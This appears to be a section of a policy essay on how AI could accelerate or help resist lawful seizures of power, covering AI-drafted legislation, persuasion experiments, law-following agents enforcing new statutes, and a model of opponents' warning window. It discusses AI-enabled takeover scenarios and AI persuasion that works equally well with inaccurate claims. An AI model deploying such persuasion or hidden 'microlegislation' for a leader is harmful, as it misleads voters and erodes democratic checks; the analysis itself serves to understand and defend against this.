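Opponents have to act within the warning window, which runs from the first public sign of a takeover until they can no longer stop it by lawful or peaceful means. A leader does most of the preparation before the window opens, so drafting the laws in a week rather than a year doesn't directly shorten it. Faster drafting can still hurt opponents because it leaves less time for someone in a ministry to leak the plan, and if a small team does the work with AI, fewer people could leak it. A leader with thirty finished bills could also introduce them all together, before anyone has read them, though this might backfire, since Israelis reacted most strongly when their justice minister announced his whole plan at once.

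### Preparing the measures

In April 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a new office that would use AI to suggest changes to the law and speed up legislation by up to 70 percent. According to the trade publication Telecom Review, the claimed speedup covers research, drafting, evaluation and enactment.

The 70 percent figure was a forecast for a system that did not exist yet. Nine months later the government was still developing it, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*, an official account of a session at Davos. By then an earlier reform had updated 90 percent of federal legislation. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the planned system as a "digital twin" of the country's law, a live copy that would propose amendments and connect to enforcement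 agencies and courts. Humans would still decide at every critical point. The government has become more cautious about speed. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that the white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", although one of the law firm's lawyers still expects rules to change more often.

The May 2025 essay *AI-Generated Law*, on Schneier on Security, calls the emphasis on speed misguided because drafting is rarely the bottleneck. People take much longer to amend a bill, trade favours and agree on its content, even in a small monarchic elite like the UAE's. The Enabling Act supports this, since it became law four days after the German cabinet approved the draft, and Hitler had lacked the votes until then.

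AI drafting is well established. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it did not tell his colleagues until afterwards. Ohio began using AI in 2020 to revise its administrative rules, and its former lieutenant governor claims this removed 2.2 million words. Neither case was related to seizing power, but the Brazilian one shows that legislators may not know who or what wrote a bill.

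The essay presents complexity as a greater concern than speed. AI can write separate rules for thousands of special cases, and a leader could hide a preference in one of them. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such provisions "microlegislation", loopholes that readers may not notice until the law takes effect. This matters for the warning window because publishing a bill gives no warning of a dangerous clause that readers can't find.

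AI might also find loopholes that already exist. Forethought argues that a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards and dismantle checks on power while plausibly denying it. Kolt and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the "legal zero-day", named after software flaws that attackers discover before anyone has fixed them. This is conjecture about AI far more capable than the systems that existed when Forethought wrote in 2025.

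Fidesz and Bukele's party both found gaps in their constitutions' amendment rules without AI. A leader with a large majority needs only competent lawyers. AI would make more difference to a leader who lacks the votes and hopes to manage without them, and law-following AI offers the most protection against that kind of leader.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that law-following agents could also search for loopholes and help close them. But a leader who finds a loophole can use it immediately, whereas opponents who find it first have to persuade a legislature to change the law. If the leader controls the legislature, opponents can only publicize the loophole.

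### Winning the vote

Better drafting doesn't shorten a waiting period, such as Italy's three months, or bring forward the election that Greece requires between its two votes. Where leaders have shortened such periods, as in El Salvador, they had the votes to do it. Hungary's government didn't have the votes in March 2020, so it had to follow the normal timetable.

AI could therefore speed up enactment mainly by helping a leader win more votes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses AI to tailor messages to voters, and his party wins landslides. The scenario is invented, but there is now good evidence that AI can change people's political opinions.

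*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

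| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

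The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, so having to defend a bad bill would not put a leader at much of a disadvantage.

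In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, so the effect isn't limited to survey answers.

The effect fades, however. The researchers surveyed participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a leader's campaign got a quarter of voters into one such conversation, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 3 points at first, but only half a point would remain ten months later. A campaign would also struggle to get so many people to chat for a quarter of an hour unpaid, whereas the researchers paid their participants.

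But a leader may need public support for only a short time. If a campaign wins a referendum or a two-thirds majority, the result stands even after opinions drift back. Talking to AI every week might also keep opinions from drifting back, but nobody yet knows whether it does.

These experiments are weaker evidence about enactment than they appear. They measured opinions on policies and small donations, while a leader needs votes for candidates or bills. The participants were online volunteers, and each conversation presented only one side. None of the experiments involved legislators, who must consider their party leaders, careers and voters. A prime minister who is five votes short may therefore gain more by offering a legislator a ministry than by persuasion.

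Opponents could use the same technology. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange texts with voters, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help small groups compete with rich ones. They also warn that the companies supplying the AI could decide which positions it will argue for. If a government can pressure those companies, as the US government pressured Anthropic over military use, its opponents may not get AI as persuasive as its own.

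### Carrying out a new law

AI could shorten the time opponents have to resist most by speeding up how a law is carried out after it passes. Human officials need training in new rules, and a government that doubts their loyalty has to replace them or win them over. It may also have too few officials. Suppose a new law lets a government review the registration of 20,000 charities, and it has 50 inspectors who each finish two reviews a week. The reviews would take almost four years, and an election would probably come before they were finished. Enough AI agents might finish the reviews in a day.

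Law-following agents would have no legal ground to hold back once the statute took effect. People may not behave very differently, since German officials mostly obeyed once Hitler's orders had a legal basis. But the agents would act faster, and the government could run as many as it could afford.

Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers to expand surveillance or enforce laws selectively against opponents. This may reduce the time opponents have to resist more than any new statute would, because the leader doesn't need to introduce a bill that would alert them. A law-following agent would audit everyone if told to, and the leader could then choose which of the results to pursue.

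How quickly an agent follows a change in the law depends on how developers build it. Kolt and colleagues observe that the target of legal alignment changes "automatically" when lawmakers amend or repeal a law, but that some technical methods will reflect the changes better than others, including when a repeal removes a constraint. They don't rank the methods by speed, so the comparison here is an inference. Updates would be slow if developers add laws to a model's training data. An agent could reflect a repeal within hours if developers put legal rules in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each task) or let it consult a legal database.

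Suppose parliament repeals a rule that police need a judge's approval to detain someone for more than a day. An agent that looked up the law before acting would start helping with longer detentions as soon as the repeal took effect. An agent that had learned the old rule in training might keep refusing until its developer retrained it or someone put the new law in its instructions. That lag would protect people, but only by accident. Developers also have good reasons to avoid this lag. Kolt and colleagues expect changes to training to cost more than changes to system prompts, and customers will want agents that know the current law.

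*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would register each AI agent to a legally responsible person and test the agent's acts against legislation and court decisions "as in force at the time of the act". The system is meant to settle who is responsible when agents cause harm, and it would serve that purpose well. It would also apply a new detention law to every registered agent the day the law took effect. The paper presents a design and lists testing it in practice among the open questions.

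A single official database would add a risk, because whoever edits it can change what every agent treats as law. In Poland, the prime minister kept a court ruling out of the official journal for two years. Lawyers could still read the ruling elsewhere, but agents that consulted only the official database might never see it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that legal doctrine could become more centralized and brittle as AI agents take on legal work.

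Developers could make agents wait, say, ninety days before acting on a law that removes a protection. But a government that had just won a vote would accuse the company of overruling parliament, and the agents would need a way to tell which laws remove protections. Having agents refuse to follow particular laws is simpler. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Such a refusal would not end after a set period, but it would not cover a law on charities.

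Following the law can also slow AI down. Kolt and colleagues suggest that existing laws, written with humans in mind, could act as a "throttle" on the speed and scale of AI and give people time to intervene. They are thinking of large-scale accidents and markets, but the point applies to takeovers too. If 2,000 charities exercise a right to a hearing before a human judge, twenty judges who each hear five cases a week need twenty weeks. The leader can remove the delay only by abolishing the hearings, and a bill that does that is much easier to recognize as a threat than one about registration.

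An AI that obeyed every order would act at least as fast as a law-following AI, and it wouldn't wait for a statute or hearings. Instant compliance is therefore no reason to prefer obedient AI to law-following AI. But because both would comply instantly, the delays seen when people carried out the laws probably overstate how long a lawful takeover would take with either kind.

### Making the takeover hard to reverse

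AI might change how much a ruler depends on other people. It can't shorten a constitutional judge's term, although a parliamentary majority can, as Hungary's did in 2026.

If a state could raise enormous sums by taxing AI companies, its leader would have less economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, and citizens would have less power to resist. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes. Forethought also worries that a leader could put loyal AI into institutions meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Both changes could bring the point of no return closer, but they depend on an economy that does not exist yet.

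Law-following agents could make a takeover easier to reverse. If they had been doing the work of the officials Péter Magyar inherited from Orbán, his majority could have changed the law and the agents would have followed it from the day it took effect. A successor could undo a takeover as quickly as the leader carried it out, provided that voters can still elect one. A leader who understands this will concentrate on electoral law and on rules that only a supermajority can change.

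### What opponents can do with the same tools

A reader commenting on the Schneier on Security essay suggested that opposition parties could use AI to find loopholes in proposed laws. Journalists have started to do something similar. Since 2024, CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, has run a public database of what state legislators say, how they vote and who gives them money, and it uses AI to suggest leads to reporters. A similar tool could read every bill on the day a government introduces it, including annexes that no human would finish reading before the vote.

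AI could also help people resist takeovers that proceed in small steps. A tool that compared a government's bills with the laws that Fidesz or Bukele's party passed might show that four unremarkable amendments, each to a different law, would together give one party control of the courts. That would help people react to the whole plan, as they did in Israel.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 bills are dangerous, and a tool catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Only 9 of its about 58 alarms would be real. Journalists could check 58 bills far more easily than 1,000, but if the tool sent every alarm straight to the public, people would soon learn to ignore it.

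Private alerts also don't solve the coordination problem, because people who get one from an AI assistant can't tell who else got the same alert. A front page or a televised speech works better for coordination.

AI can help draft a lawsuit within hours, although the draft needs checking. In July 2025, a federal judge in Denver fined two lawyers $3,000 each over an AI-assisted brief that cited nonexistent cases. But drafting is rarely the main delay here either. Prussia's ousted ministers sued within a day in February 1933, and the court had still not ruled when the Enabling Act passed. Faster drafting could even slow the courts if everyone files more lawsuits.

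In Germany and Hungary, opponents mostly knew what was happening but lacked the votes, or the trust in one another, to stop it. AI that reads bills would not have given the Hungarian opposition any more seats. It would help more where the outcome is close and the danger is hard to see, for example where a few legislators in the governing party don't know what a bill does. Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with the legislature as well as the executive, so that legislators voting on a leader's bills have tools as good as the drafters have.

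### Halving the window

Under the formula for delay, the invented rate of 0.5 percent a day gives opponents about a 23 percent chance of stopping a takeover that lasts 52 days. If AI halves the window to 26 days, the chance falls to about 12 percent. Opponents would then need a daily chance of 1 percent to get back to 23 percent, because the result depends only on the daily chance multiplied by the number of days. If AI cut the window to a quarter, or 13 days, they would need 2 percent.

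This assumes that opponents can act from the first day, but they need time to understand the plan, agree on a response and organize it. The last three rows of the table subtract that time from the window.

| Length of takeover | Time needed to organize | Days left to act | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 days | None | 52 | 23% |
| 26 days | None | 26 | 12% |
| 52 days | 14 days | 38 | 17% |
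| 26 days | 14 days | 12 | 6% |
| 26 days | 3 days | 23 | 11% |

If opponents need two weeks to organize, halving the length of the takeover cuts their chance of stopping it by about two thirds. To make up for this, they would need a daily chance of stopping it of almost 1.6 percent. Tools that let them organize in three days would recover nearly half of the loss. Even organizing instantly would raise their overall chance to only 12 percent, so to recover the rest they would also have to become more effective on each remaining day.

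There is no evidence yet that AI has halved the length of any takeover or doubled opponents' daily chance of stopping one. Halving Hitler's 52-day takeover would have been difficult because about a month of it was an election campaign, which AI would not have shortened. AI could save time mostly after the election, by doing work that used to require thousands of officials.

The formula also spreads the chance of stopping a takeover evenly over time, whereas Polish and Hungarian voters had most of their chance on election days. Suppose a takeover needs 600 days and there is a fair election on day 500. If AI shortens the takeover to 450 days, the leader would finish before the election, but the formula lowers the chance of stopping it only from 95 percent to 89 percent.
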